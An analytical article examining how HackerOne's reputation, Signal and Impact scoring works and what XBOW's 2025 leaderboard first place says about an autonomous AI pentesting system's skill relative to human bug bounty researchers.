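# Bug bounty leaderboard rankings as evidence of human-level hacking skill

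## How bug bounty reports become leaderboard points

A bug bounty leaderboard is a public ranking of the people and companies that report security flaws through a bug bounty platform, a service that passes reports from outside researchers to the organizations whose systems they tested. In 2025, XBOW, an autonomous security testing system built by a company of the same name, reached "the top spot on the US leaderboard" of HackerOne, one of the leading platforms, as the company put it in *The Road to Top 1*. Whether first place shows that the system hacks as well as an expert human depends first on what the leaderboard counts, and HackerOne publishes its rules in some detail.

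### From submission to verdict

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. The organization lists the websites, apps and other assets that researchers may test (the program's scope) and pays more for more serious flaws. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is a channel for reporting flaws to an organization, usually without payment. HackerOne hosts both types of program and has a free version of the VDP, Essential VDP, which Security Informed (2024) described as a product for organizations new to vulnerability disclosure.

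HackerOne's *Report States* lists "new" as a report's first state. The report then goes through triage, the first check of whether the flaw is real, in scope and not yet known. If a program buys HackerOne's triage service, a HackerOne analyst always reviews the report, according to HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, an essay by one of these analysts. The organization's own team then looks at the result and can change the verdict or the severity. If the reviewers need more information to reproduce the flaw, they ask for it, and a report that waits more than 30 days for an answer closes automatically, without penalty to the researcher.

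A report that passes this stage becomes "triaged", meaning the program has confirmed the flaw but not yet fixed it. After fixing the flaw, the program can ask the researcher to retest it, and then marks the report "resolved". A report in either state counts as accepted.

Reports closed in other ways earn fewer points or none. A program closes a report as "informative" when it is accurate or useful but does not require a fix under the program's rules. HackerOne notes that programs often use this label for out-of-scope submissions and accepted risks. A "duplicate" describes an issue that someone else already reported or that the organization already knew about, and programs can also use the label when one fix resolves several reports. A "not applicable" report contains no valid security issue within the program's scope. "Spam" covers abuse, advertising, and submissions that describe no legitimate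 vulnerability. Researchers can also close their own reports before triage confirms them.

### What each verdict is worth

HackerOne introduced its points, which it calls reputation, in October 2014 to help security teams deal with invalid reports. On average, only 19% of the reports to its programs were valid, according to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, and reviewers at Facebook were reading more than 20 invalid reports for every valid one. A researcher's reputation gave a security team some idea of whose reports deserved attention. HackerOne still defines reputation as a measure of how likely a finding is to be relevant and actionable, and it limits how many reports a researcher can submit once their reputation drops. From the beginning, it also used reputation to order its public lists of researchers.

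The values below come from HackerOne's help page *Reputation*, except for the row on duplicates of informative reports, which comes from *Report States*.

| Outcome of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, filed before the original was fixed or public | +2 |
| Duplicate filed after the fix of the original but before its publication | 0 |
| Duplicate of an informative report | 0 |
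| Informative | 0 |
| Not applicable, closed by the researcher (or a duplicate of such a report) | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was already public | −5 |
| Duplicate of a not applicable report | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty at least one standard deviation above the program's mean | +50 |
| Bounty above the mean by less than that | +25 |
| Bounty at the mean, or below it by up to one standard deviation | +15 |
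| Smaller bounty | +10 |

Every researcher starts with 100 points and cannot fall below 0. HackerOne adds 7 points when a program triages a report, but takes them back if the program later reopens the bug or closes the report as anything other than resolved.

Bounty points are added to the 7, and they depend on how a payment compares with what the same program usually pays. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the program's bounties spread around their mean, sets the boundaries between point levels. Suppose one program pays $300 on average with a standard deviation of $150, and another pays $5,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. A $450 bounty from the first earns 50 points, while a $4,500 bounty from the second earns only 15, despite being ten times as much money. The rule makes small programs worth a researcher's time, presumably by design, but it also removes most of the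 information about how hard the target was. A flaw in a neglected website can earn as many points as one in a payment system that hundreds of people have already searched, if both bounties are unusually large for their programs.

A new program has paid too few bounties for a meaningful mean, so each of its first ten earns 10 points, whatever its size. After the tenth, HackerOne recalculates the points from the program's mean and standard deviation. Someone who finds a very serious flaw in a new program might have 17 points for it one month and 57 the next without doing more work.

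Three cases show how the sums come out:

- An accepted report without a bounty, which is the normal case at a VDP, earns 7 points.
- An accepted report with a bounty in the top band earns 7 + 50 = 57.
- A duplicate of a valid report earns 2 points if the original was still unfixed and unpublished, nothing if the organization had already fixed it, and −5 if the original was public for anyone to read.

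Eight accepted VDP reports earn 56 points, one fewer than a single accepted report with a top bounty. That single report would also offset the penalties for eleven reports marked not applicable, with 2 points left over.

An account's point total has no upper limit, and HackerOne does not adjust it for the hours spent, the staff or machines behind the account, or the targets searched without finding anything. A researcher loses points for a failed attempt only by submitting it and having the program reject it in a way that carries a penalty. Someone who finds ten flaws in ten applications earns the same total as a company that finds ten in ten thousand, if the verdicts and bounties match.

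Invalid reports lower a researcher's total. An accepted report adds 7 points and one closed as not applicable subtracts 5, so a researcher who earns no bounties breaks even with five accepted reports for every seven closed as not applicable. The limit on submissions also tightens as reputation falls. An operator that can check its findings before submitting them avoids both penalties, however many false leads it discards.

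Each collaborator on a report receives the full points for its verdict, but collaborators split the points for the bounty. Three people who share one accepted report therefore collect 21 points between them for the verdict. Retesting a report adds 2 points, and a bonus, unlike a bounty, adds none. If one researcher files several reports with the same root cause, the program can close the extras as duplicates, which leaves the researcher with the points for one.

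### Signal, Impact and the 90-day score

HackerOne saw early on that Reputation, a running total, favours volume. The company wrote in *Expanding Reputation* (version last edited in 2016) that Reputation "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and it added two averages, Signal and Impact, to show how a researcher had earned the total. *Signal & Impact* gives their current definitions.

Signal is a researcher's average reputation per report, a measure of how often their reports are valid. It ranges from −10, for someone who sends only spam, to 7, for someone whose counted reports are all resolved. HackerOne calculates it once a researcher has more than three closed reports, and excludes self-closed, duplicate and informative reports.

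Impact is the average reputation a researcher earns per bounty, which measures how large the bounties are by the standards of the programs that paid them. It ranges from 0 to 50, and a researcher needs more than three bounties to receive a score. It excludes self-closed reports, duplicates, and any report to a program that offers no bounties.

HackerOne illustrates the difference between reputation, Signal and Impact with two invented researchers, Alice and Bob, who each have 141 reputation points. A ranking by reputation would put them level, but Alice's reports are more often valid (a Signal of 4.6 against Bob's 2.09) and earn larger bounties relative to what each program usually pays (an Impact of 15.83 against 9.5).

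Signal excludes informative reports, so it can stay high even when most of a researcher's reports are not accepted. A researcher with 20 resolved reports and 5 not applicable ones has 140 − 25 = 115 points, which, divided by 25 reports, gives a Signal of 4.6, the same as Alice's. If the researcher then files 75 informative reports, the share of accepted reports falls from 80% to 20%, but Signal stays at 4.6. Under the 2016 definition, which excluded self-closed reports and duplicates but counted informative ones, it would have dropped to 1.15. The exclusion may date from a later revision of the formulas. *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, johnk's announcement on HackerOne's blog, listed "peace of mind" for researchers whose reports end up as informative among the revision's aims. HackerOne did not apply that revision to past reports, so a long-standing researcher's total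 can mix points from older and newer rules.

Programs use Signal to limit who can submit reports. The *HackerOne Signal Requirement* for Node.js, a widely used software platform, sets a minimum Signal of 1.0 but lets newcomers without a Signal send a limited number of reports.

The two averages enter a ranking formula on HackerOne's 90-day leaderboard, which shows the top 100 researchers by their activity over the last 90 days. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* gives the calculation:

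score = reputation × Signal percentile × Impact percentile

Each percentile ranks a researcher against everyone eligible. To be eligible, a researcher must gain reputation, have a Signal of at least zero and not breach the code of conduct within the period. Multiplying reputation by the Signal and Impact percentiles changes the order a good deal. A researcher with 1,000 points at the 50th percentile for Signal and the 40th for Impact scores 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200. One with 400 points at the 90th and 80th percentiles scores 400 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 288 and ranks higher.

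HackerOne built its 90-day leaderboard to decide who gets invited to private programs, which are closed to other researchers. Long explained in *Introducing The 90 day Hacker Leaderboard and Revamped Invitations* that invitations had previously been based on an all-time score, which discouraged newcomers. Higher-ranked researchers are now more likely to receive each invitation.

### Which formula orders which ranking

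XBOW's first place was based on total reputation points. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, a summary of HackerOne's early experience with AI systems that search for flaws with little human direction, co-founder Michiel Prins wrote that the system had climbed to the top of the US leaderboard "measured by reputation". HackerOne's *Leaderboards* likewise describes a main ranking based on reputation and country rankings based on reputation gain. Other lists are more restricted. One counts only points from high and critical flaws, others count only points from a single category of flaw or type of asset, and another includes only researchers whose first valid report is less than 90 days old.

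When HackerOne later changed its leaderboard to separate individual researchers from companies and other groups, Prins said in an interview in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that it would "still prioritize quality through the Signal and Impact metrics". Those metrics describe the researchers on the list and help order the 90-day leaderboard, but the stated formula for the main and country rankings doesn't include them. In those rankings, a researcher with a mediocre Signal and many accepted reports can finish ahead of one with a perfect Signal and fewer accepted reports.

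The meaning of a rank also depends on the period it covers and whether it is a country ranking. Years ago HackerOne redesigned its leaderboard to restart every three months, with views by quarter, by year and for all time, because newcomers had little hope against people with more than 10,000 points. Someone with no earlier record can therefore finish first in a quarter. Country rankings include only researchers who have chosen to list their country in their profile.

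The second setting is the kind of program. Since the changes in HackerOne's *October 2024 Changelog* (2024), visitors can rank researchers by points from bounty programs, VDPs, or both. An accepted VDP report adds 7 points in the VDP and combined views and none in the bounty view. The same flaw can earn up to 57 points at a bounty program, 7 at an ordinary VDP and none at a free Essential VDP. HackerOne said it split the rankings because researchers preferred to compete with others who do the same kind of work. Bugcrowd, a competing platform, stopped giving points for VDP reports after researchers seeking points swamped these programs and some knowingly submitted duplicates.

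A claim to first place is thus incomplete without its country, its period and its view. (HackerOne also has a separate set of points, which HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program* introduced in September 2025 for prizes; VDP reports earn none of those, and they are not reputation.)

### Acceptance is a program's judgment

The points in the table all depend on the program's verdict on a report. Part of that verdict is technical, because the program has to determine whether the flaw exists. But the organization also decides what it considers a risk, what is in scope, and whether two reports describe the same problem.

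A researcher's points depend partly on how a program's reviewers classify each report. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's instructions for its reviewers, lets them close a report as informative if they regard it as a feature request. They may open a work item for an out-of-scope report if it contains something they can act on. They treat a report as a duplicate if the issue is already in GitLab's own tracker, even if no outside researcher has reported it. When one fix would cover several instances of a known flaw, HackerOne's *Severity* advises programs to consider the further ones duplicates or to offer a much smaller reward for them. A duplicate earns the researcher at most 2 points, compared with at least 7 for an accepted report.

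*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that reviewers also consider who sent a report. It used 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports to 316 programs, 8,542 valid and 1,400 invalid. Most of the paper examines whether language models can predict the verdict from a report's text. GPT-5 matched the human verdict in 82% of the test cases but recognized only about 28% of the invalid reports. Many of its errors involved plausible reports that were out of scope, which the text alone does not reveal.

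To compare reporters, they converted each report into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Within each category of flaw, they selected pairs of reports with a similarity score above 0.8 and different verdicts, which gave 259 pairs. They ranked the verdicts from resolved down through informative and not applicable to spam, and compared the two reporters' reputations. The reporter with the higher reputation had received the better verdict in 155 pairs (59.85%) and the worse verdict in 25.48%. In the remaining 14.67%, the two had equal reputations. Excluding these ties, the reporter with the higher reputation received the better verdict in 155 of 221 pairs, or 70%.

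In a second test, which focused on borderline reports, Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa, on past verdicts and examined the reports it would have rejected. Human reviewers had accepted 59.26% of these when the reporter's reputation was in the upper half, and 31.21% when it was in the lower half. Zheng and colleagues concluded that reviewers are more lenient toward researchers with high reputations, though they called the evidence preliminary.

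This evidence of reviewer bias is weaker than the percentages suggest. The first test kept only pairs with different verdicts, so it shows that similar reports can receive different verdicts, but not how often this happens. Reputation is also a sum of past verdicts, so researchers with high reputation generally send valid reports, and they may include better evidence in videos and attachments, which a comparison of texts misses. The second test has the same problem. If high-reputation researchers submit more valid reports, then more of their reports that a fallible model rejects will turn out to be valid, even if reviewers are perfectly impartial.

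The paper's example pair of reports does not settle the matter either. Two researchers reported the same weakness, which can let an attacker trick visitors into clicking on something they cannot see. Palo Alto Software fixed it after a report from a researcher with a reputation of 8,342, while Kubernetes closed a report from one with a reputation of 44 as informative, saying that no sensitive action was at stake. The two organizations have different websites, so both verdicts could be right. The pair is therefore better evidence that the program affects the outcome than that favouritism toward the reporter does.

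About 86% of the reports in the sample were valid, compared with the 19% that HackerOne gave for its programs in 2014, so published reports are probably better than typical ones. Zheng and colleagues warn that private programs may work differently.

Still, a small bias in close cases would matter more for leaderboard rankings than for any single verdict. Accepted reports raise a researcher's reputation and therefore their place in the 90-day ranking. A higher place brings invitations to private programs where fewer people are searching for bugs. If reviewers there also give researchers they recognize the benefit of the doubt, an early lead will grow somewhat faster than the researcher's skill.

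## XBOW's first place on HackerOne in 2025

Oege de Moor, a former Oxford computer science professor who had overseen GitHub's AI coding tool Copilot, founded XBOW in January 2024. Its product automates the work of a penetration tester, a professional hired to attack a system with permission and report its weaknesses. De Moor said that a test of a single system costs $18,000 on average and takes a few weeks (*One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, 2025). XBOW first tried its product on practice challenges and open-source software, then moved to HackerOne, where the product had no access to source code and the bug bounty programs judged its findings.

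### Which rankings XBOW led

On June 24, 2025, XBOW announced that its system ranked first in the United States on HackerOne. In the announcement, XBOW did not state what period the ranking covered or whether it counted points from bounty programs, VDPs or both.

The ranking probably covered a single quarter. XBOW called the result surprising because it "didn't have a buffer of untriaged reports from previous quarters". Such a buffer helps when rankings restart every quarter, because older reports can still earn points in the new one. The ranking probably also included vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), because XBOW attributed most of its triaged reports to them. An American researcher who had not listed a country could have outscored XBOW without appearing above it.

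Other reports from 2025 put XBOW sixth worldwide at the time of the June announcement, and first on a ranking of VDP points. Neither ranking appears in XBOW's June and August posts, so both are less certain than its US ranking. If XBOW was sixth worldwide, five accounts that were not on the US list had more points than it did.

On August 18, XBOW's head of security, Waisman (2025), wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had "reached #1 globally in Q2", though the summary at the top of his post leaves out the quarter. He dated the achievement to the previous week, "right before BlackHat", a security conference held in early August. This is puzzling because the second quarter ended on June 30. Late verdicts on spring reports could have raised XBOW's second-quarter ranking in August if HackerOne credits points to the quarter of submission. But XBOW's remark about its missing buffer suggests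 that points count when the verdict arrives.

| Place | Area | Period | Programs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, announced June 24 | United States | Not stated, probably one quarter | Not stated, probably all |
| Sixth, reported for June | Worldwide | Not stated | Not stated |
| First, reported in 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | VDPs |
| First, announced August 18 | Worldwide | Second quarter of 2025 | Not stated |

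Press coverage left out some of these limits. Jacobs wrote in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* that XBOW had "risen to the top of the HackerOne leaderboard", in a sentence that named no country. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one reader looked up XBOW's public profile, found that it "shows a different picture", and asked for a link to the ranking behind the claim.

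### What happened to the reports

XBOW said it had submitted "nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities". It published the outcomes in more detail than all but a few researchers do. The shares below are calculated from its counts.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
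| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |
| Total | 1,044 | 100% |

The total falls short of 1,060 by up to 16 reports, and XBOW does not account for the difference.

Programs had accepted 433 of the 1,044 reports (those marked resolved or triaged), or 41.5%. Another 158 were new or pending and had no verdict yet. Excluding them raises the accepted share to 433 of 886, or 48.9%. If programs had later accepted all 158, the share of all 1,044 reports would have been 56.6%. Waisman's August post gives no updated counts.

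Seven in ten of the accepted reports were triaged but not resolved. XBOW said these came mostly from VDPs that "acknowledged the issue but did not proceed to resolution". It also said that around 45% of its findings were awaiting resolution, which roughly matches the total of triaged, new and pending reports (461, or 44%). XBOW presented this backlog as a sign of "the volume and impact of the submissions". The backlog does show volume, but it is doubtful evidence of impact, since organizations tend to fix their most dangerous flaws first and let minor ones wait.

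Duplicate reports usually describe real flaws, so a report can be correct without being accepted. Adding the 208 duplicates to the accepted reports gives 641 of 886, or 72%. That is a better estimate of how often XBOW found a real flaw, while the 49% better reflects how often it reported a new one that the organization considered worth fixing. XBOW attributed many of the reports marked "informative" to program rules, such as rules that exclude flaws in other companies' software or whole classes of attack. But programs publish those rules, and checking them is part of a bug bounty researcher's job.

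Only 36 reports, 4% of those with a verdict, were closed as not applicable, most of them by XBOW's own staff. This is a good record, and XBOW's Signal must have looked even better because it ignores duplicates, informative reports and self-closed ones. If fewer than half of the 36 carried a penalty and only resolved reports counted in XBOW's favour, its Signal would be at least (130 × 7 − 17 × 5) ÷ 147 = 5.6, on a scale with a maximum of 7. A reader could not tell from that score that programs had accepted about half of the reports they judged.

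In its June post, XBOW claims more than its figures support. It writes that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real issue, but a few paragraphs later it lists 453 reports that programs or XBOW staff had closed as duplicate, informative or not applicable. It also mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" reported over time, yet puts the number submitted at just under 1,060.

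Later accounts simplified or changed the figures. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) credited XBOW with "over 1,000 new vulnerabilities", which counts every submission as a new vulnerability. Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*, gave 132 resolved reports, while XBOW's post has 130, and listed the 36 not applicable reports as "considered applicable". NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gave 285 reported vulnerabilities without explaining what that figure included.

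XBOW's results also varied widely between programs. A Hacker News reader pointed out that, on XBOW's profile, 22 of 24 closed reports to Walt Disney were valid (92%), compared with 3 of 43 to AT&T (7%). Other commenters said that AT&T pays up to $5,000 while Disney pays no bounties, so more people may already have searched AT&T's systems. They also said that AT&T's program covers fewer sites and has more exclusions. The counts can't separate these two effects, but an overall acceptance rate depends heavily on the mix of programs.

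### What the severity counts include

XBOW reported that program owners had classified its submissions from the 90 days before the announcement as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Of these 885 submissions, 59% were medium and 33% were high or critical.

XBOW had only 433 accepted reports, so at least 452 of the 885 reports with a severity rating must have had some other status. Adding every open report and every duplicate to the accepted ones gives 799, which is 86 short. Even if all 16 unexplained reports are among the 885, at least 70 of the rated reports ended as informative or not applicable. Some ratings may have been attached at submission and left in place because the program had no reason to revise them.

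It is therefore unclear from these counts how many serious flaws XBOW found. All 296 critical and high reports could be among the 433 accepted. It is also possible, though very unlikely, that none were, because the 589 medium and low reports could account for all 433. A table of severity by outcome would settle this, but XBOW did not publish one.

Severity also has less influence on the ranking than The Star suggested when it wrote that hackers get more points for more severe issues. Under HackerOne's rules, severity affects points only through the bounty, so a critical flaw reported to a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which pays no bounty, earns no more points than a trivial one.

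### How far accepted reports alone would go

At 7 points each, 433 accepted reports earn 3,031 points before any bounty. A researcher with nothing but top bounties, at 57 points per report, would need about 53 accepted reports to match that. XBOW's actual total was different, for several reasons:

- Bounties added to it, but XBOW did not disclose how many it received.
- The 208 duplicates could have added as much as 416 points, or subtracted as much as 1,040 if they all repeated public or invalid reports. Many probably earned nothing.
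- Penalties for not applicable reports were small. If XBOW's staff closed more than half of the 36 themselves, the rest cost at most 85 points.
- Any accepted report to an Essential VDP earned nothing.
- The 158 open reports could still have brought in up to 1,106 points after June.
- XBOW held 2,121 of the 3,031 points for flaws that nobody had yet fixed, and HackerOne could still take these back.

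The estimate also ignores the 100 starting points and any retests, but it is accurate enough to show how large a total XBOW could build from many ordinary findings alone.

### The score of about 17

Another published number partly makes up for the missing bounties. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* paraphrased Prins as describing "a high number of bugs solved but a reputation score of around 17", and took this as a sign of lower- and medium-severity issues.

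Seventeen cannot be XBOW's reputation. Three accepted reports would be enough to earn 21 points. The number fits Impact, the average reputation per bounty. (CyberScoop mentions an "impact score" elsewhere, but describes it as a rating assigned to each bug.)

A bounty earns 10, 15, 25 or 50 points, and XBOW's averaged 17. At most 17.5% of them could have earned 50 points, and only if all the others earned 10 (0.175 × 50 + 0.825 × 10 = 17). By the same method, at most 47% could have been above the program's mean bounty, so more than half were at or below it.

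That is less damning than it sounds, because bounties tend to be many small payments and a few very large ones, so most of anyone's bounties fall below the mean. Neither CyberScoop nor HackerOne gives an average Impact for comparison. The flat 10 points for early bounties would also lower the score of anyone who worked on new programs.

Unpaid reports may also have lowered XBOW's Impact. In HackerOne's example, an invented researcher named Bob has an Impact below 10, the smallest award for a bounty, so the average apparently includes some zeros, perhaps from reports that a paying program closed without payment. If XBOW's many informative reports counted as zeros, its bounties averaged more than 17, and the limits of 17.5% and 47% would be too low.

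Either way, an Impact of 17 doesn't suggest that XBOW specialized in exceptional finds. As a rough estimate, if XBOW had received one bounty for each of its 130 resolved reports, at 17 points each, the bounties would have added 2,210 points and brought its total to 5,241. HackerOne's leading researchers already had more than 10,000 points years earlier, which is another reason to think that XBOW led a quarterly ranking and not an all-time one.

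Jacobs reported that XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% higher than that of its closest human competitor. On a total of 5,241 points, that lead is roughly 1,050. About 150 accepted VDP reports would earn that many points, and XBOW had 303 triaged reports, mostly from VDPs. Reports to organizations that pay nothing may therefore have supplied the whole lead. The runner-up may also have had VDP points, so this doesn't prove that XBOW would have lost on a ranking of bounty programs alone, but it makes the missing information about the view important.

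### How hard the flaws were to find

Prins, whose company had just ranked XBOW first, told CyberScoop that tools of this kind "excel in volume" but do not yet excel "in business impact". The badges on XBOW's profile were for data leaks, XML exposure, cross-site scripting, command injection and access control. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart, Electronic Arts and the US federal government, called these "surface material" compared with more in-depth campaigns. De Moor disagreed and said that XBOW would publish examples of more complex bugs in the coming weeks.

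Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such tools find "vary pretty wildly in impact" but are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. He argued that language models work well with firm instructions and clear feedback, which these flaws provide because a test either succeeds or fails. Ellis still saw some value in such work, because the internet is full of these errors and a machine can look for them around the clock.

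These criticisms concern different properties. A flaw that is easy to confirm can still be hard to find, and one that took ingenuity to find may do little damage. Koran's evidence is the weakest of the three, because a badge identifies a flaw's category, not the difficulty of the particular case. Command injection can let an attacker run commands on an organization's server, which is very serious whether or not the category is familiar.

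XBOW's best-documented finding on HackerOne at the time illustrates the difference. The June post highlighted a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' product for connecting employees to a company network, and said it affected over 2,000 hosts. The flaw allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs their own script in someone else's browser.

Palo Alto Networks' security advisory, *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS*, credits XBOW with discovering the flaw and rates its severity as low, at 2.0 out of 10 on a standard scale. The rating rises to 5.5, or medium, when an optional feature called Clientless VPN is switched on. Without an adjustment for the state of known exploits, the two scores are 5.1 and 6.9. The victim must click on a specially made link, and the main danger is phishing that leads to stolen passwords. The company knew of no malicious use. XBOW's showcase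 therefore supports Prins on severity, because the flaw was new and widespread but its likely damage was limited.

De Moor's case is stronger on difficulty. In *Breaking the Shield*, XBOW's account of the discovery, Muñoz (2025) describes how the system failed repeatedly before it succeeded. Muñoz, a security researcher at the company, admits that he would probably have moved on from the part of the application that contained the flaw, because it looked like a fixed response with nothing to test. The system then found the same weakness in other parts of the product. XBOW also retested the first protective measure that Palo Alto Networks released and found it incomplete, and the advisory now recommends an updated version that covers additional variants. A simple scanner that tries a fixed list of tests would have struggled to do all this.

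But Muñoz also mentions some advantages XBOW had. Its staff had directed the system to look specifically for cross-site scripting in this application. The underlying language model already had many of the product's page addresses from its training data, which a human tester would have needed time to collect. Muñoz adds that a more experienced tester who knew such products might have proceeded much as XBOW did. The flaw was also easy to confirm, as Ellis would have predicted, because an automated browser can check whether a script has run. Finally, the account is a vendor's description of a success it chose to present, and it doesn't record how many similar applications the system searched without finding a flaw.

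The GlobalProtect case raises a further doubt about the report counts. Many organizations use the product, and several of them may run bug bounty programs. A researcher who finds one flaw in it can report it to each program and earn points from every one that accepts it. XBOW did not say how many of its reports concerned GlobalProtect, but its complaint about programs that exclude flaws in third-party software suggests that it reported such flaws to the organizations using the software. Its 433 accepted reports may therefore cover considerably fewer than 433 different weaknesses.

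Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an XBOW researcher, said on Hacker News that many of the other findings were "quite critical", and that cross-site scripting was frequent because it is a common flaw everywhere. XBOW listed the categories of its findings but not the number in each. Some of the categories can be very damaging, such as remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database. Dolan-Gavitt also pointed to a serious flaw in Scoold, a question-and-answer application, that let outsiders bypass the login and read files. However, XBOW found that flaw during earlier work on open-source software, where its system could read the source code. He said the company needed approval from the affected organizations before it could publish more of its HackerOne results.

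The public evidence from mid-2025 supports Ellis's description fairly well and shows that Koran's was too dismissive. XBOW could search persistently and adapt its tests, at least when there was a clear check on whether it had succeeded. De Moor conceded to Bloomberg that it did poorly with flaws in a product's design logic and had to be told, for example, that prescriptions on a medical website should be private.

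The difficulty of the targets is harder to judge. Waisman called them "thousands of real, hardened targets", and de Moor named Amazon, PayPal and Sony among the companies that had received valid reports. But large companies own many neglected websites, so a company's fame is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone had searched a particular site. A Hacker News commenter argued that "best bug hunter in the US" was the wrong conclusion because most HackerOne programs pay little and fail to attract the best researchers. The commenter still considered the result important, because organizations have far more easy bugs than skilled people willing to look for them.

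### The claim to match human researchers

XBOW had made a similar claim before it had a leaderboard rank. De Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, based that claim on 104 challenges that the company had commissioned from penetration testing firms. A year later, Waisman presented HackerOne as the test that such artificial exercises could not provide. He wrote that first place had "decisively answered" whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and that AI could "perform at the highest level of security research".

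If the August claim is accurate, the rank is direct evidence that XBOW matched human hackers in the sense of earning as many reputation points in a quarter as any individual on the platform. The programs that judged its reports were independent, had not designed their systems with XBOW in mind, and accepted hundreds of the reports. Few other tests of AI systems in 2025 had those strengths.

To meet the different standard of the highest level of security research, XBOW would have to find the kind of flaw that the best researchers find, on targets they consider worth their time. A high reputation total could come from such finds or from several hundred ordinary ones. The figures that might help tell which (a modest Impact, many reports to VDPs, mostly medium severity) look more like a record of ordinary finds. Prins similarly compared XBOW to hackers who earn their living from lots of small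 bugs. Matching the output of the most productive of these human hackers is an achievement, but a narrower one than Waisman described.

De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounties had so far brought in less than the system cost to run, though he expected computing to become cheaper. A person might have made a profit from the same results, or might have given up long before submitting a thousand reports.

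Waisman wrote in his own post that XBOW would take over routine tasks from penetration testers so that they could work on new classes of vulnerability and "the application-specific bugs that matter most". Both are kinds of work that the ranking could not test. He also announced that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and focus on testing customers' software before release.

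## What people did in XBOW's bug bounty work

In its June 2025 announcement, XBOW wrote that its system "requires no human input". The same post describes manual work on program rules and a security team that reviewed the findings before submission. If this work made a large difference, XBOW's first place was a joint result of the software and the company's staff, and is weaker evidence of what the software can do alone.

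### One report from start to finish

The table traces a report of cross-site scripting, the type of flaw XBOW found in GlobalProtect. The steps come from XBOW's post and de Moor's interview with CyberScoop.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Read the program's scope and rules | Language models, with "some manual curation" |
| Find more web addresses within the scope | Software |
| Score the addresses as targets | Software that XBOW's engineers built for the purpose |
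| Group near-identical sites | Software |
| Start the test, with login details if needed | Staff, or the targeting software |
| Search for a flaw | The AI system |
| Confirm the flaw | A validator |
| Review the finding before submission | XBOW's security team |
| Submit the report | Not stated |
| Accept or reject the report | The bug bounty program |

Programs write their rules for people, and XBOW had some trouble turning them into instructions for a machine. One program removed XBOW because its rules did not allow "automatic scanners". Such bans may be fairly common. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the developer of another AI hacking agent, found that of 590 programs, 131 (22%) prohibited automated tools, 198 discouraged or limited them, 259 did not mention them and 2 expressly allowed them. These counts are rough, because the developer sorted the policies by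 keyword search and did not publish the data. In mid-2025 Prins urged programs to rephrase such bans and judge the quality of the findings instead.

XBOW left the search for vulnerabilities to the AI system. According to XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, a summary of a podcast with one of its security researchers, a coordinating agent directs "solvers" that each pursue a single goal, using a browser and programs they write as they go.

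### Choosing where to look

HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a startup has the resources to test, so XBOW's engineers built a scoring system to find the targets that would "maximize our return on investment". The score depended on a site's appearance, its login forms, its underlying technologies, the number of reachable pages and functions, and whether it had a firewall or other protection.

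Scoring sites well increases the number of valid reports even if the system gets no better at finding flaws. Suppose a company has enough computing power to test 1,000 of 100,000 sites, and its system would find a reportable flaw on 1% of the 100,000. Testing 1,000 sites at random would yield about 10 flaws. If the scoring picks out sites where the rate is 5%, testing 1,000 of those would yield about 50.

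XBOW also grouped sites that were nearly the same, such as the test copies that large organizations keep of their websites. It compared short fingerprints of each site's content and screenshots, which are similar when the sites are similar. If a program's 400 addresses lead to 100 different sites with four copies each, testing one copy of each takes a quarter of the computing. Skipping the other copies loses little, since a program can close reports with the same root cause as duplicates. But XBOW noted that a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others, so one discovery could lead to several reports if a program counted them separately. XBOW did not say how often this happened.

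Human bug bounty researchers also choose their targets, and knowing where to look is part of their skill. But it is a different skill from finding a flaw in a given application, and the ranking combines the two. A customer who hires XBOW to test one particular website benefits from the search for flaws but not from the scoring of targets, so the ranking probably overstates how often the system will find something for that customer.

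The scoring also makes it harder to assess Waisman's description of the targets as "hardened". XBOW listed firewalls among its criteria but didn't say whether having one raised or lowered a site's score. If firewalls lowered the score, the system spent more of its time on weakly protected sites.

### How a validator confirms a flaw

A validator is an automated check that tries to confirm or refute a flaw that an AI system reports. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), the slides of a Black Hat talk, uses the example of a medical test to explain why XBOW needed validators. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill but also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of the positive results are correct. Real flaws are also rare, and a language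 model is much less reliable at detecting them than this test is at detecting the disease.

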